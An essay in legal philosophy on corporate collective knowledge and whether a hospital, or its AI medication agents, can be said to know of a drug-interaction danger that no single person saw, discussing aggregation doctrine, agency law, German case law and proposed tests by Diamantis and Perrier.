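Critics of aggregation say that it turns negligence into knowledge. If each employee knows one harmless fact, the worst that anyone has done is fail to pass it on. That may be careless, or it may be nobody's fault. The law already covers carelessness, with lower penalties than for knowing violations. A court that pools the facts exposes the company to the higher penalties without finding anything worse in its conduct.

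The appeals court in the bank case thought a separate instruction on wilfulness would protect companies that were merely careless. SAIC's trial is evidence that such protection can fail. The trial judge told the jury that an honest mistake or mere negligence was not enough, but Tatel thought the pooling instruction undermined this warning by giving the jury another way to find knowledge.

The same argument applies to mistakes. In *Mohammad Ali Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France*, Silberman (1996) considered 575 carpets shipped from Austria to Virginia. Air France's staff packed them in breach of the airline's own rules. Its cargo agent, Dynair, then left them outdoors for five days with some extra plastic over them, and they got wet in the rain. An international treaty capped the airline's liability unless there was "willful misconduct", and the trial judge found that the lapses, taken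 together, amounted to it.

Silberman reversed the decision. He found no evidence that the packers knew the carpets would be left out in bad weather, or that Dynair's staff expected rain and knew that the packaging would let it in. Nobody was aware of a serious risk, and adding up the mistakes did not change that. Judge Wald, dissenting, would have allowed a finding of recklessness if the risk was so obvious that the carrier should have known about it. Silberman also said it was difficult to lump together the acts of two separate corporations. A court would have the same difficulty if it combined a hospital's chart with a developer's weights.

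I think the negligence argument is right about cases like the carpets, and accepting it hurts the victim less than it may seem to. Air France had conceded negligence and still had to pay up to the cap. SAIC remained liable for breach of contract, though only for the $78. A patient who bled could sue the hospital for negligence without proving that anyone knew.

The argument is less convincing when the failure to communicate was worse than careless. The False Claims Act covers that case because it counts reckless disregard as knowledge. Under a criminal statute that uses only the word "knowingly", a prosecutor may have to rely on wilful blindness, which does not cover an executive who keeps other people ignorant.

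### Knowing everything that follows

A second argument concerns logic. Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, points out that an infinite number of conclusions follow from any set of facts. If a company knows all of them, it is logically omniscient. The assumption that causes the trouble is easy to state. Write *K*φ for "the company knows φ". Then:

If *K*φ holds, and φ logically implies ψ, then *K*ψ holds.

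This looks harmless when the implication is obvious. Somebody who knows that she is holding a square presumably knows that it is not a circle. The implication is less obvious in Diamantis's example, the equation 4*x* = *x*⁵ + 3*x*³, which factors as *x*(*x*² − 1)(*x*² + 4) = 0, so its only real solutions are 0, 1 and −1. Most people who have read the equation do not know the solutions, but a mathematician might see them at once, so how obvious an implication is depends on who is reasoning.

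This argument cannot rule out all aggregation because, as Diamantis says, the same problem arises for individuals. We cannot sensibly treat a person as knowing everything that follows from what she knows, or nothing that does. The argument shows that a court that adds up knowledge must limit the conclusions it draws, but not where the limit should be.

The single-knower rule has a practical advantage. Whether Smith realised that General Physics had an unfair advantage is a question of fact, and lawyers can ask him and his colleagues about it. When a judge pools facts that nobody put together, nobody can testify to having drawn the conclusion, and the judge has to choose which inferences to attribute to the company.

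### Whether the bank case needed the doctrine

Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argue in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that scholars have misread *Bank of New England*, and that it and the cases before it implicitly relied on wilful blindness. According to Elliott's summary in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, they dismiss the broad version of the doctrine as "a frightening bedtime story".

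They have a good case about the bank, since its head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report them. The trucking cases fit their argument less well. Nobody at Sawyer Transport admitted to putting the two sets of records together. Because of the inspector's earlier warning, wilful blindness could still explain that case, but Neville gave a different reason.

Elliott instead objects that it is contradictory to say a company already knows what it is doing wrong and is also wilfully avoiding that knowledge. The two seem compatible, because a company can hold two facts in separate offices and avoid learning what they imply together by taking care that nobody compares them. Elliott's practical worry is more serious. If no individual chose not to know, a court has to decide whether the company as a whole did, and it may have little evidence except impressions of the company's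 culture.

If Hagemann and Grinstein are right about the history, the court stated a rule it did not need. That weakens the precedent, but the rule may still be a good one.

### The company that divides itself on purpose

All three arguments face the objection that a company could gain immunity by dividing its information. Courts have blocked the crudest ways of doing this. Under Shedd's ruling, a company can't escape liability by leaving certification to a segregated office. Nyquist and colleagues cite a 1986 case in which an appeals court refused to let a tax preparer escape a perjury charge by having an innocent employee sign the false return. Tatel's remarks about structure would cover a contractor that arranged its departments to avoid finding out.

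All of these answers work best against a company that divided itself deliberately, or at least recklessly, and the person suing has to prove that it did. This could be difficult with AI agents, which engineers may keep apart either to protect privacy or to limit liability. Without evidence such as an incriminating email, the patient would have trouble proving which reason applied. On a strict single-knower view, the hospital would not have known of the danger in either case.

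### Whether a group can know what its members do not

Philosophers have a similar dispute about groups in general. Jennifer Lackey, in *What Is Justified Group Belief?* (2016), argues that a group justifiably believes something only if a significant percentage of the members whose role gives them a say justifiably believe it themselves. The group also loses its justification if a full and rational sharing of the members' evidence would undercut the belief. On this account, evidence scattered among the members cannot give the group a belief that they lack.

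Diamantis reads this as an account of group knowledge and finds it too strict for the law. If one teller knew that a report was due, that would satisfy respondeat superior, but on Lackey's account the bank might still not know, because one teller is too small a share of the staff. Lackey's view therefore supports the courts that refuse to combine different employees' partial knowledge, but not their willingness to treat one employee's knowledge as the company's.

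Alexander Bird defends the opposite position in *Social Knowing* (2010). He argues that an organised group can know something that no member knows, much as an organism can do things that no single organ does. In his view, such a group produces statements, has procedures meant to make them true, and uses them in its further thinking or action. He says a scientific community can know a result printed in a journal even after everyone has forgotten it, because anyone who needs the result can look it up. Lackey objects that this separates knowledge from action. We normally expect a knower to be able to act on what it knows, and a group cannot act on a fact if all its members are unaware of it.

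Bird attributes knowledge to groups more readily than Lackey does, but his view would not obviously make the hospital a knower in the stored version. Nothing in that system was set up to bring the two drug records together, so it never produced a statement about the danger. The case for saying the hospital knew is stronger in the flagged version. The hospital built the monitor to detect dangerous orders, and the monitor's score went into a queue for the staff to act on, so Bird could say that the hospital knew. Lackey could answer that nobody in the hospital believed anything about this patient, and that this is why the patient received the drug.

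### Newspaper files and model weights

The Supreme Court considered a store of unread information in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Alabama, and some of its details were wrong. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, sued for libel. The Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

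Stories in the Times's own files contradicted the advertisement. Justice William Brennan wrote that having those stories on file did not establish that the Times knew of the errors, because the relevant state of mind was that of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. Those people had relied on the sponsors' good reputation and had not checked the files, which Brennan thought was negligent at most.

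A Georgia trial court applied the same standard to a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it produced a false summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist realized the summary was wrong and did not publish it. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that a reasonable reader who had seen the warnings about errors would not have taken the output as fact. On actual malice, she held that Walters needed evidence that OpenAI was aware this statement was probably false, and that knowing ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes was not enough. By the same reasoning, a hospital that knows its assistant occasionally misses drug interactions does not thereby know that the assistant has missed one in a particular case.

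Sullivan's case applies quite directly to the hospital's logs and charts, which are files in the ordinary sense. The weights are harder to classify. The clippings in the Times's files played no part in the decision to print the advertisement, which would have run unchanged without them. A model's weights, by contrast, help to produce every word of its output, and the assistant can use the pharmacology in them without looking it up. In that respect, the weights are more like what a pharmacist remembers from her training than a textbook on her shelf.

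But remembering a fact does not make someone aware of a danger either. A pharmacist who learned years ago that warfarin and fluconazole interact, but sees only the fluconazole order, is not aware of any danger to this patient. Both agents are in the same position in the stored version, so the single-knower view leads to the same conclusion whether the weights are files or a mind.

The classification starts to matter in the combined version, because the pattern in the second agent's activations is closer to noticing something than to having a clipping in a drawer. If a court accepted the agent as a knower, it would not need to aggregate knowledge. But it would still have to explain why a program's state of mind should count, when Brennan considered the people responsible for the advertisement and Cason considered what OpenAI itself was aware of.

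## The case for imputing what was within easy reach

A court could take a middle view and hold that the hospital knew what it could easily have worked out from the information it had, but not what would have taken weeks of research. Adding up everything in the hospital's system would mean that it knew of every hazard that follows from its charts and the whole of published pharmacology, while requiring a single knower would mean that it knew of no danger, even when a ten-second check would have revealed one.

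### What an agent had reason to know

American agency law already contains a modest version of this idea. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the subject, charges a principal, the person or company an agent acts for, with facts the agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. DeMott, who led the drafting, illustrates "reason to know" with Dora, who is selling a property for Henry. Dora sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundations. She knows that sawdust is a sign of termites, but she looks no further because she doesn't want to delay the sale. She has reason to know that the building probably has termites. The law charges Henry with that fact too, and the buyer may have a claim against him.

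Suppose instead that Dora never looks at the building. If she had a duty to inspect it, DeMott would say that she "should know" about the termites, but this is a separate category that imputation does not cover. Henry may still be liable if he owed the buyer an inspection and left it to Dora. His liability would then rest on the failure to inspect, and would not require treating him as if he knew about the termites.

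The sawdust was in front of Dora, so she only had to draw a conclusion. If she had stayed away, she would have had to gather the evidence too. Agency law treats Henry as knowing the conclusion she could have drawn, partly because agents would otherwise have a reason to avoid drawing conclusions from what they see. It does not treat him as knowing evidence she never collected.

Courts disagree about whether it matters where the agent learned a fact. If Bernard, the art collector's agent, hears about Maisie's lien at a dinner party, most American courts would treat his client as knowing about it. English courts are less likely to. DeMott describes an 1884 case in which a company's secretary learned at a relative's funeral, where a solicitor read out the family papers, that somebody had a claim over some of the company's shares. The court held that the company had no notice of the claim, because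 the secretary was not at the funeral on its behalf. American courts make an exception for confidences, so they don't impute to one client what a lawyer must keep secret for another.

They also make an exception for disloyal agents. Loewenstein (2013) explains in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* that the law does not impute knowledge that an agent acquires through conduct entirely adverse to the principal. If a bookkeeper embezzles from her employer, for example, the law does not treat the employer as knowing about the theft. The exception is narrow because the conduct must be entirely adverse. A medication assistant that overlooks a drug interaction makes a mistake while serving the hospital, so the exception would not help the hospital even if the assistant counted as its agent.

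Section 5.03 works well for a human pharmacist who has both drugs on her screen but isn't paying attention. She has reason to know of the danger, and so does the hospital. In the stored version of the example, no person or program has both facts about the patient. But the Restatement's official comment on the section treats an organisation as having the collective knowledge of its employees and other agents, whatever its internal structure, as long as that knowledge is material to their duties. A court could therefore combine what the hospital's nurses, doctors and pharmacists knew, though it would still have to decide which conclusions to draw from the combined knowledge.

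In the combined version, the second AI agent has both entries, and the pharmacology is in its weights. A human employee with those three pieces of information would have reason to know of the danger, and nobody would need to examine their internal activity for signs that they had noticed it. But Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, writes that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary, so the hospital can't be charged under this rule with what its software had reason to know.

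### A duty to keep information and look it up

German courts have made a company's knowledge depend on how well it handles information, although they started from a narrow statute. Section 166 of the German Civil Code applies when the legal effect of a declaration, such as an offer to buy land, depends on what somebody knew or ought to have known. Under the section, the court considers what the representative who made the declaration knew or ought to have known, and ignores what the representative's colleagues knew.

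Over the twentieth century, the courts stretched this provision to cover employees who had no power to sign anything. The business only had to have given them a task to handle on their own responsibility, which included taking note of information and passing it on where necessary. The courts reasoned that a business that delegates work gives up the chance to learn the facts itself, but can control that risk by organising the work well. They also reasoned that a business that benefits from dividing up the work should bear the disadvantages.

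On 2 February 1996 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, turned this reasoning into a duty to organise information. A company must make sure that its staff store information likely to matter later, pass it to the colleagues who need it, and look it up when they have reason to. If they fail, the court treats the company as knowing what they would have found in properly kept files. The aim is to put someone who deals with a company in the same position as someone who deals with an individual, since an individual would have known all the facts.

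The duty has limits. Whether the staff should have recorded a fact depends on how likely it seemed at the time to matter later, not on how much it turned out to matter. Whether they should have looked it up depends on what reason they had to look and how much searching was reasonable. A German court would therefore have to consider the burden of checking, a complaint Neville dismissed in the Sawyer Transport case.

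In the stored version, the hospital had recorded the warfarin properly, but the first agent did not pass the entry on and the second did not look it up. A new prescription is an obvious occasion to check what else a patient is taking, so a court that applied the 1996 ruling would probably treat the hospital as knowing about the warfarin. The patient's claim might still face difficulty if she brought it in tort (civil wrongs outside contract), because German lawyers disagree about whether knowledge can be imputed there.

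### Effort and obviousness

Diamantis proposes a test that would let American criminal courts add up what a company's employees know but limit the conclusions the courts draw from the total. Under this test, a company knows whatever any employee knows within the scope of the job. It also knows whatever follows from its employees' combined knowledge, as long as the inference is not too distant. An inference is more distant the more effort it would take and the less obvious it is.

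Effort means the money this particular company would have to spend to design, install and run a system that gathered the facts and enabled an employee to draw the conclusion. Facts scattered among many people cost more to collect than facts held by a few, and figures are easier to process automatically than descriptions. A large company has more to search through, but it can often use one system for several purposes.

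To decide whether an inference is obvious, a court would pick a group of companies similar to the one on trial in size, industry and complexity, and ask how many have systems that would draw the same conclusion from similar facts. An inference can be obvious in this sense even if the company on trial missed it, just as 2 + 3 is an obvious sum for adults even if one of them struggles with it.

The two tellers who each paid out $5,500 on the same day show how the test works. Suppose that software to add up each account's withdrawals costs little and that 95 out of 100 comparable banks use it. The bank then knows that a report was due, although no employee does. Now suppose that the money came from accounts in the names of two shell companies. The bank's files contain enough to show that one man owns both, but the details are spread over a dozen departments and only three of the 100 comparable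 banks would have connected them, so the bank does not know that a report was due.

Diamantis insists that this is stricter than asking what a reasonable company would have found out. He counts an inference as obvious only if a "significant supermajority" of peers would draw it, rather than a simple majority, and only if drawing it is relatively effortless. He cites a warning from the legal scholar Warren Seavey, who imagined a man who goes to medical college but is too lazy or stupid to become a doctor. If the law charged people with everything they could have learned with reasonable effort, this man would be held for life to what the average physician knows. Product liability law, by contrast, holds a manufacturer to an expert's knowledge of its field.

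Diamantis's test is also separate from wilful blindness, since nobody at the company has to have suspected anything or avoided finding out.

Diamantis considered borrowing a theory of group knowledge from philosophy. Frederick Schmitt argues that a group can know something that no member knows if the group's belief rests on a reason that every member would accept as the group's. Diamantis replies that 100,000 employees would agree on very few such reasons, and fewer still on technical subjects. Under Schmitt's theory, a company could get rid of most of its expertise, for legal purposes, by hiring one untrained summer intern.

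### Whether the test gives companies the right incentives

Diamantis's first argument for the test is about deterrence. He explains on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that each dollar a company spends on compliance prevents less crime than the one before. At some point another dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm, so spending it is a waste. That point varies between companies. Pollution can do great damage and may be cheap to monitor, while in another industry the harm may be small and the monitoring expensive.

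Neither existing rule accounts for this. Respondeat superior gives a company little reason to bring scattered facts together, and the collective knowledge doctrine gives it no obvious point at which to stop. Diamantis quotes a 1992 court decision warning that charging a corporation with everything each employee knows "would likely paralyze" it. Under his own test, a company is responsible for conclusions it could have reached cheaply, so it has a reason to pay for cheap checks but not for expensive ones.

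The standard also rises as technology improves. Software can reduce the effort an inference takes, and the inference becomes more obvious when other companies buy the software. A company can therefore come to "know" more without anything changing inside it. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because society should want more compliance when compliance is cheaper. Regulators could speed up the process by encouraging an industry to adopt a particular check.

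The argument is incomplete because the best level of spending depends on the harm at stake, which neither effort nor obviousness measures. A check that costs a hospital a million dollars a year may be well worth having if it prevents several deaths. Diamantis leaves the weighing of harm to whoever decides how distant is too distant, and he concedes that nobody is likely to have enough data to find the ideal cut-off. In practice, courts would decide case by case.

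Both measures can also favour neglectful companies. Diamantis says that a company with poor compliance systems has to work harder to reach a given conclusion, as a beginner does with a mathematical problem. So by his measure of effort, years of neglect make the company less likely to count as knowing. Comparing it with its peers corrects for that if the peers are careful. If the whole industry has neglected an easy check, the inference doesn't count as obvious for any of them, and they all benefit until a regulator steps in.

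The test would also be more expensive to apply. A court would need expert witnesses on what a system would have cost and how many competitors had one, and a single expert can cost more than $100,000. Companies would find it harder to predict what a court would say they knew. Diamantis accepts these drawbacks because he thinks the present rules cause much greater harm through crime and wasteful compliance.

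### Whether it punishes the right companies

Diamantis's second argument is about retribution, or giving wrongdoers the punishment they deserve. Psychological studies suggest that people blame a close-knit organisation much as they blame a person, and that their blame depends on what they think it knew. He concludes that courts should decide what a company knew the same way they decide what an individual knew.

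Courts already have a method for deciding what people with specialist training knew. Suppose a doctor denies realising that a patient's redness and swelling meant an advanced infection. Jurors can't judge the denial from their own experience, so the lawyers call other doctors to testify about how easy the diagnosis was and whether most doctors would have made it. The easier and more obvious the diagnosis was, the less the jury will believe the denial. Diamantis points out that his test uses the same two factors.

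But in the doctor's case, ease and obviousness are evidence of what was actually in her mind. The jury concludes from them that she must have noticed, and if it believes she was too exhausted to notice, it should find that she did not know. In the company's case, everyone may agree that no employee made the connection. Ease and obviousness then can't be evidence that someone did, so imputing knowledge to the company means accepting them as a substitute for it.

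Supporters of the single-knower view will say that this is still negligence, even if it is called knowledge. Failing to do an almost effortless check that nearly every competitor does fits the Model Penal Code's definition of negligence quite well. A test can require more than ordinary carelessness without establishing knowledge.

Diamantis answers that knowledge itself matters less in criminal law than whether a state of mind is as blameworthy as knowledge. The law already punishes wilfully blind people as if they knew. The dispute therefore depends on whether running a business without an easy and universal safeguard is as blameworthy as running it while knowing what the safeguard would reveal. It may be if the company left out the safeguard to save a little money. That is much less plausible if an engineer forgot to connect two databases, yet the test gives the same result in both cases.

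### A formula for easy access

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to replace this kind of judgement with a calculation. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for extended cognition, the idea that a notebook somebody relies on can be part of their mind. Perrier applies the idea to a company's databases, search tools and language models, and defines what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it can find something out.

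The basic unit is a pipeline, meaning any procedure that the company could use to establish a fact. It can go wrong at three stages. A search may miss the right record or return the wrong one, with probability *e*₁. A language model may misstate what the record contains, with probability *e*₂. A final check may pass a wrong answer or reject a right one, with probability *e*₃. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is:

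total error = 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)(1 − *e*₃)

Perrier then discounts for time. If the pipeline takes a time *T* on average, and τ is a reference time chosen to suit the context, then:

access factor = 1 / (1 + *T*/τ)

An instant answer has an access factor of 1, and one that takes exactly τ has a factor of one half. The score multiplies speed by reliability:

score = access factor × (1 − total error)

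The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available pipeline. If that score reaches a threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact.

In the flagged version of the hospital example, the queue holds 300 orders, each order needs two minutes of a pharmacist's time, and τ is 60 minutes. If the error rates at the three stages are 5%, 2% and 1%, the chance of getting through all three without an error is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.922, so the total error is about 7.8%.

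If the queue lists the highest monitor scores first and this order is fifth, the pharmacist reads it within 10 minutes. The access factor is 1/(1 + 10/60), or about 0.857, and the score is about 0.79. If the queue is in no particular order, she may have to read all 300, which takes 10 hours. The access factor is 1/(1 + 600/60), or about 0.091, and the score is about 0.08. With the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in a simulation, the hospital knows about the danger only if the queue is sorted.

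That result is sensible in one respect, because the formula reflects a real difference in how easily the staff could have found the flag. Assuming that the errors are independent also makes little difference here. If the errors always happened together, the total would be 5%, and if they never did, it would be 8%, so the score for the sorted queue would vary only between 0.79 and 0.81. Perrier recommends measuring the combined error directly when the stages are likely to fail together.

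### What the formula leaves to judgement

The choice of τ matters far more. The table uses the same error rates and the same 0.7 threshold throughout.

| Time needed | Reference time τ | Access factor | Score | Does the hospital "know"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.86 | 0.79 | Yes |
| 10 hours | 60 minutes | 0.09 | 0.08 | No |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.50 | 0.46 | No |
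| 10 hours | 40 hours | 0.80 | 0.74 | Yes |

Information that takes ten hours to find counts as known if the reference time, τ, is a working week, but even information that takes ten minutes to find does not if τ is ten minutes. Someone has to choose τ and the threshold. Perrier says they should reflect the context, the stakes and the legal standard, and suggests working out thresholds from regulators' guidance and past enforcement, but nobody has done that yet.

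Perrier's own simulation shows how odd the results can be. It compares two invented companies with the same 62 documents. One uses a slow keyword search, and the other searches by meaning and uses a language model to check the results. On one task, the first company found everything it needed, without errors, in a simulated 5.9 seconds, but its score of 0.63 fell short of the threshold. The second took about two seconds and scored 0.83. These figures imply a τ of about ten seconds. Few judges would accept that a company lacked easy access to a fact because finding it took six seconds.

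For medication, a natural choice for τ is the time left before the patient takes the drug, but even that does not fit the formula very well. A search that finishes just as the nurse hands over the tablet gets half the credit for speed, and one that finishes nine hours later still gets some, whereas a doctor would want a cut-off rather than a gradual decline.

Hindsight is a harder problem, because the score depends on the best pipeline, which is easy to identify once the patient has bled. An expert could tell the court that opening this one flag takes two minutes, which gives a score of about 0.89 whether or not the hospital sorted its queue. But nobody knew beforehand which flag to open, so a fair calculation would have to use the time needed to find it among the others, or to check every order. The German court dealt with a similar problem by asking how important a fact seemed when the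 staff came across it, and Perrier's formula has no equivalent.

Perrier is also unclear about which pipelines count as available. For constructive knowledge, Perrier writes that a suitable pipeline must have "existed within the firm's information system", but one of the examples is a bank that had the data and staff to build a better money-laundering detector and never built it, to save money. The detector's score would include the time it takes to run but not the cost of building it. Diamantis's measure of effort handles this better because it includes designing and installing the system.

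The error rate can also mislead. Perrier proposes to estimate it as the share of wrong answers on test cases. If one order in a thousand is dangerous, a program that labels every order safe is wrong only 0.1% of the time. Because it is also instant, it would score 0.999 without detecting any danger. A court would need separate figures for missed dangers and false alarms.

### A low score does not mean that the answer is no

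The most basic mistake is about what the score measures. In one of Perrier's examples, a manufacturer monitors its medical devices to test the claim that fewer than 0.05% of them fail, and one day the system reports a failure rate of 0.1%. Perrier writes that the claim therefore gets a low score, that the low score means the claim is false, and that the manufacturer now knows about a possible defect.

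The conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from the formula. The only inputs are speed and error rates, and neither depends on whether the monitor finds the devices safe or dangerous. A fast and reliable monitor gets a high score either way. A low score would mean the monitor was slow or unreliable, which would give the manufacturer less reason to believe its report.

The formula also gives a claim and its opposite the same score. The same query settles whether the warfarin patient's order is safe or dangerous, so both statements score 0.79. If the threshold is 0.7, the hospital "knows" both that the order is safe and that it is dangerous. The score makes more sense as a measure of whether the hospital could readily have found out which was true. A court would then establish separately that the order was dangerous and charge the hospital with knowing that.

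Perrier distinguishes this capacity from actual knowledge, which requires that the company has run the pipeline. For actual knowledge, Perrier also replaces the measured error rates with cautious upper limits that depend on how much testing the company has done. Suppose the hospital tested each of the three stages on 1,000 cases. At 95% confidence for each stage, the standard statistical formula that Perrier gives adds about 3.9 percentage points to each error rate. The score for the sorted queue drops from 0.79 to just under 0.70, and the hospital no longer counts as having actual knowledge. With 10,000 test cases per stage, the score would be 0.76 and the hospital would still have actual knowledge. This is a reasonable way to decide how far to trust a monitor, but it means that a hospital can reduce what it counts as knowing by running fewer tests.

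### The hospital under both tests

Diamantis's test can apply to the stored version even if no software counts as a knower. A nurse entered the warfarin in the chart, a doctor ordered the fluconazole, and the hospital's pharmacists know that the two drugs interact. Together they know all the premises, so the remaining question is how much effort it would have taken to reach the conclusion. It would probably have taken little, since the hospital runs both AI agents and both records carry the same patient number. An engineer could have added the first agent's drug list to the second agent's input.

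Whether the danger was obvious would depend on which hospitals this one is compared with. If nearly every hospital of its size automatically checks new orders against the patient's other drugs, the danger was obvious, and the hospital counts as having known of it. The hospital's lawyers might argue for comparing it only with hospitals that use AI medication assistants. If most of those rented the same assistant, with the same gap between its agents, few of them would have caught the interaction either. Under that comparison, the more hospitals used the faulty assistant, the less likely each would be to count as knowing of the danger.

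A query comparing the chart with the order would take seconds. With the same error rates and a τ of 60 minutes, it would score about 0.92 on Perrier's approach. The hospital would have constructive knowledge if such a query counted as available, but Perrier leaves unclear whether it would.

Under either test, the difference between the stored and combined versions matters little. In the combined version, the second agent already has both drugs in its input, so finding the danger would take slightly less work. An engineer would only have to instruct the agent to report interactions, without connecting anything. On the middle view, whether the agent believed anything is irrelevant, and a pattern in its activations matters only if it makes the danger easier for the staff to discover.

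The two tests treat the flagged version differently. In Perrier's examples, a company has actual knowledge as soon as its software returns a reliable result, so the hospital would know when the monitor produced its score, before anyone had opened the queue. This is a very broad use of "actual", since no person was aware of the danger. For Diamantis, an employee has to know the fact or be able to infer it with little effort. An unread flag would count against the hospital because it was easy to read, but it would count less if the staff had 300 flags to get through and no way to tell which were serious.

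They differ most if the interaction appears only in an obscure journal that was in the model's training data but that no doctor or pharmacist at the hospital has read. Diamantis's test starts from what employees know, so the hospital does not know of the danger, however easy it would have been to ask the assistant. Perrier treats language models as part of the company's means of finding things out. A question to the assistant takes seconds, so if its answers about rare interactions are reliable enough, the hospital has constructive knowledge of the danger even though nobody there has heard of it.

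## Should the model itself be said to know?

In the combined version of the hospital example, the second AI agent has all the relevant information. If that agent counts as a knower, a court does not have to combine the information in different parts or ask what information was easily accessible.

"The model knew" can mean that the model had the information, that it is to blame for not acting on it, or that somebody else, such as the hospital, counts as knowing whatever the model knew. The first can be true when the other two are false. A lawyer who learns a client's secret has the information, but she is not to blame for keeping it from her other clients, and under the exception for confidences they do not count as knowing it. So evidence that a model had information about a danger does not settle whether the model was at fault or whether the hospital knew.

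### The only place where the facts meet

The nurse, the doctor and the pharmacists each had only part of the information, so no human in the example was in the second agent's position.

The pattern in the agent's activations could also have affected what the agent did, unlike the clippings in the New York Times's files. If the pattern would have led the agent to warn any doctor who asked whether the order was safe, it would have played part of the role that a belief plays in a person.

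Another argument compares AI systems with companies. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a corporation's way of making decisions can satisfy the main conditions for being responsible. The law professors Abbott and Sarch draw on that book in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They describe a corporation that learns from its employees that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. The corporation has gathered the information, and its conduct shows that it gave the townspeople too little weight. If an organisation can do this without a brain of its own, lacking a brain does not rule out a machine doing the same. List extended the comparison to AI in a 2021 paper, arguing tentatively that some artificial systems could be responsible agents too.

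The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks, because corporations are made of people. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised non-human persons, including Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but they have always acted through human officeholders. A court can question, prosecute or replace those people. This difference is a good reason to hesitate before blaming a machine, but it doesn't affect whether the machine has information.

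Some lawyers have gone further than List. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three models of liability, one of which would make the AI system itself criminally liable. He saw no substantive legal difference between convicting a corporation and convicting an AI system that met every element of an offence, including the mental one.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White were more interested in business than in crime. Their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) treats software as having knowledge that the law might attribute to its user, and considers how difficult attribution becomes when the software exceeds its instructions. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, object that Chopra and White had fairly predictable tools in mind, such as a shopping website. A modern agent given a broad goal may make its own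 plan and start other agents to carry it out, so its user may have little idea what it is doing.

### A test for what a program knows

Abbott and Sarch suggest how a court could decide whether a program knew something. They borrow from philosophers who explain belief as a set of dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. On their proposal, an AI system knows a fact F if it has enough of the right dispositions, such as these:

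- It would answer yes if somebody asked, in a relevant way, whether F was practically certain.
- It would revise its plans on learning that F was not practically certain.
- It behaves as if F were practically certain.

Recklessness would require the system to be aware only of a substantial risk. Experts might testify in general terms about how such systems work, without having to examine the code.

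The second agent would probably pass the test for knowing that this patient is about to take both drugs. It would list both if asked, and it would change the list if the doctor cancelled the order. It is less clear whether the agent knows that the order puts her at substantial risk of bleeding. It might well say so if asked, but it has just confirmed the order, which a medication assistant should not do if it treats the risk as real. These dispositions conflict, and Abbott and Sarch do not say how many are enough for knowledge.

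This is awkward, because the cases that matter are those in which nobody acted on the information. Someone might blame the agent for failing to act, but under the test that failure is also evidence that the agent did not know. People ignore what they know too, as the pharmacist did when she read the flag and moved on, but she can at least testify about what she understood at the time.

Asking the agent afterwards is less informative than it seems, because the question becomes part of the agent's input and the agent may work out the danger for the first time while answering. A correct answer would show that it could have identified the danger, but not that it did so when it confirmed the order.

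A court would also have to decide what the knower is. Both of the hospital's agents run on the same weights. If the knower is an individual agent, with its own instructions and input, then neither agent knows of the danger in the stored version. If the knower is the model, then one knower received both facts, though in separate computations, along with whatever every other customer sent it that day. Treating all of that as one mind's knowledge would still be aggregation, and it would extend across every business that uses the model, so the individual agent is a much better candidate.

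### Blaming the machine

Abbott and Sarch start with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for an art exhibition in Switzerland. The Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything but the Ecstasy. The program's makers were easy to find, but Abbott and Sarch are more concerned with what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable person is criminally at fault.

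They argue that an AI system could be culpable in the legal sense, which is less demanding than the moral one. A person is criminally culpable if their conduct shows insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. If developers build a system to take account of people's interests and legal requirements, and it behaves in a way inconsistent with doing so, a court could find that its conduct shows the same insufficient regard. The medication assistant might be culpable in this sense. But an agent that failed to use the information it had looks the same from outside as one that took the danger into account and went ahead, and only the second resembles a person who disregards a risk.

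Abbott and Sarch also suggest a shortcut modelled on the collective knowledge doctrine. If developers were reckless in designing or testing a system, a court could treat the system as if it had been reckless. This reverses the usual direction of imputation, since a human state of mind would pass to the machine. It also relies on a narrower version of the doctrine than Bownes stated. They take the doctrine to require culpable interference with the flow of information, whereas Bownes said that a company knows the total of what its parts know.

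An obvious objection is that a prosecutor who can prove the developers were reckless should charge the developers. More generally, some human may always be at fault for what a machine does. Abbott and Sarch reply that finding that fault could require the state to criminalise momentary lapses of attention and small mistakes about priorities, and to search through companies for them. They would rather accept that some harms occur without any human being criminally responsible. List and Pettit call a similar gap for groups a "responsibility deficit", although Abbott and Sarch doubt in a footnote whether such deficits arise.

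Although they worked out how a court might find that a machine knew something, they conclude that punishing AI systems isn't justified. Punishment would require radical changes to the law, could harm innocent owners, and might lead to claims that AI systems should have rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same benefits.

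### Knowledge with nowhere to go

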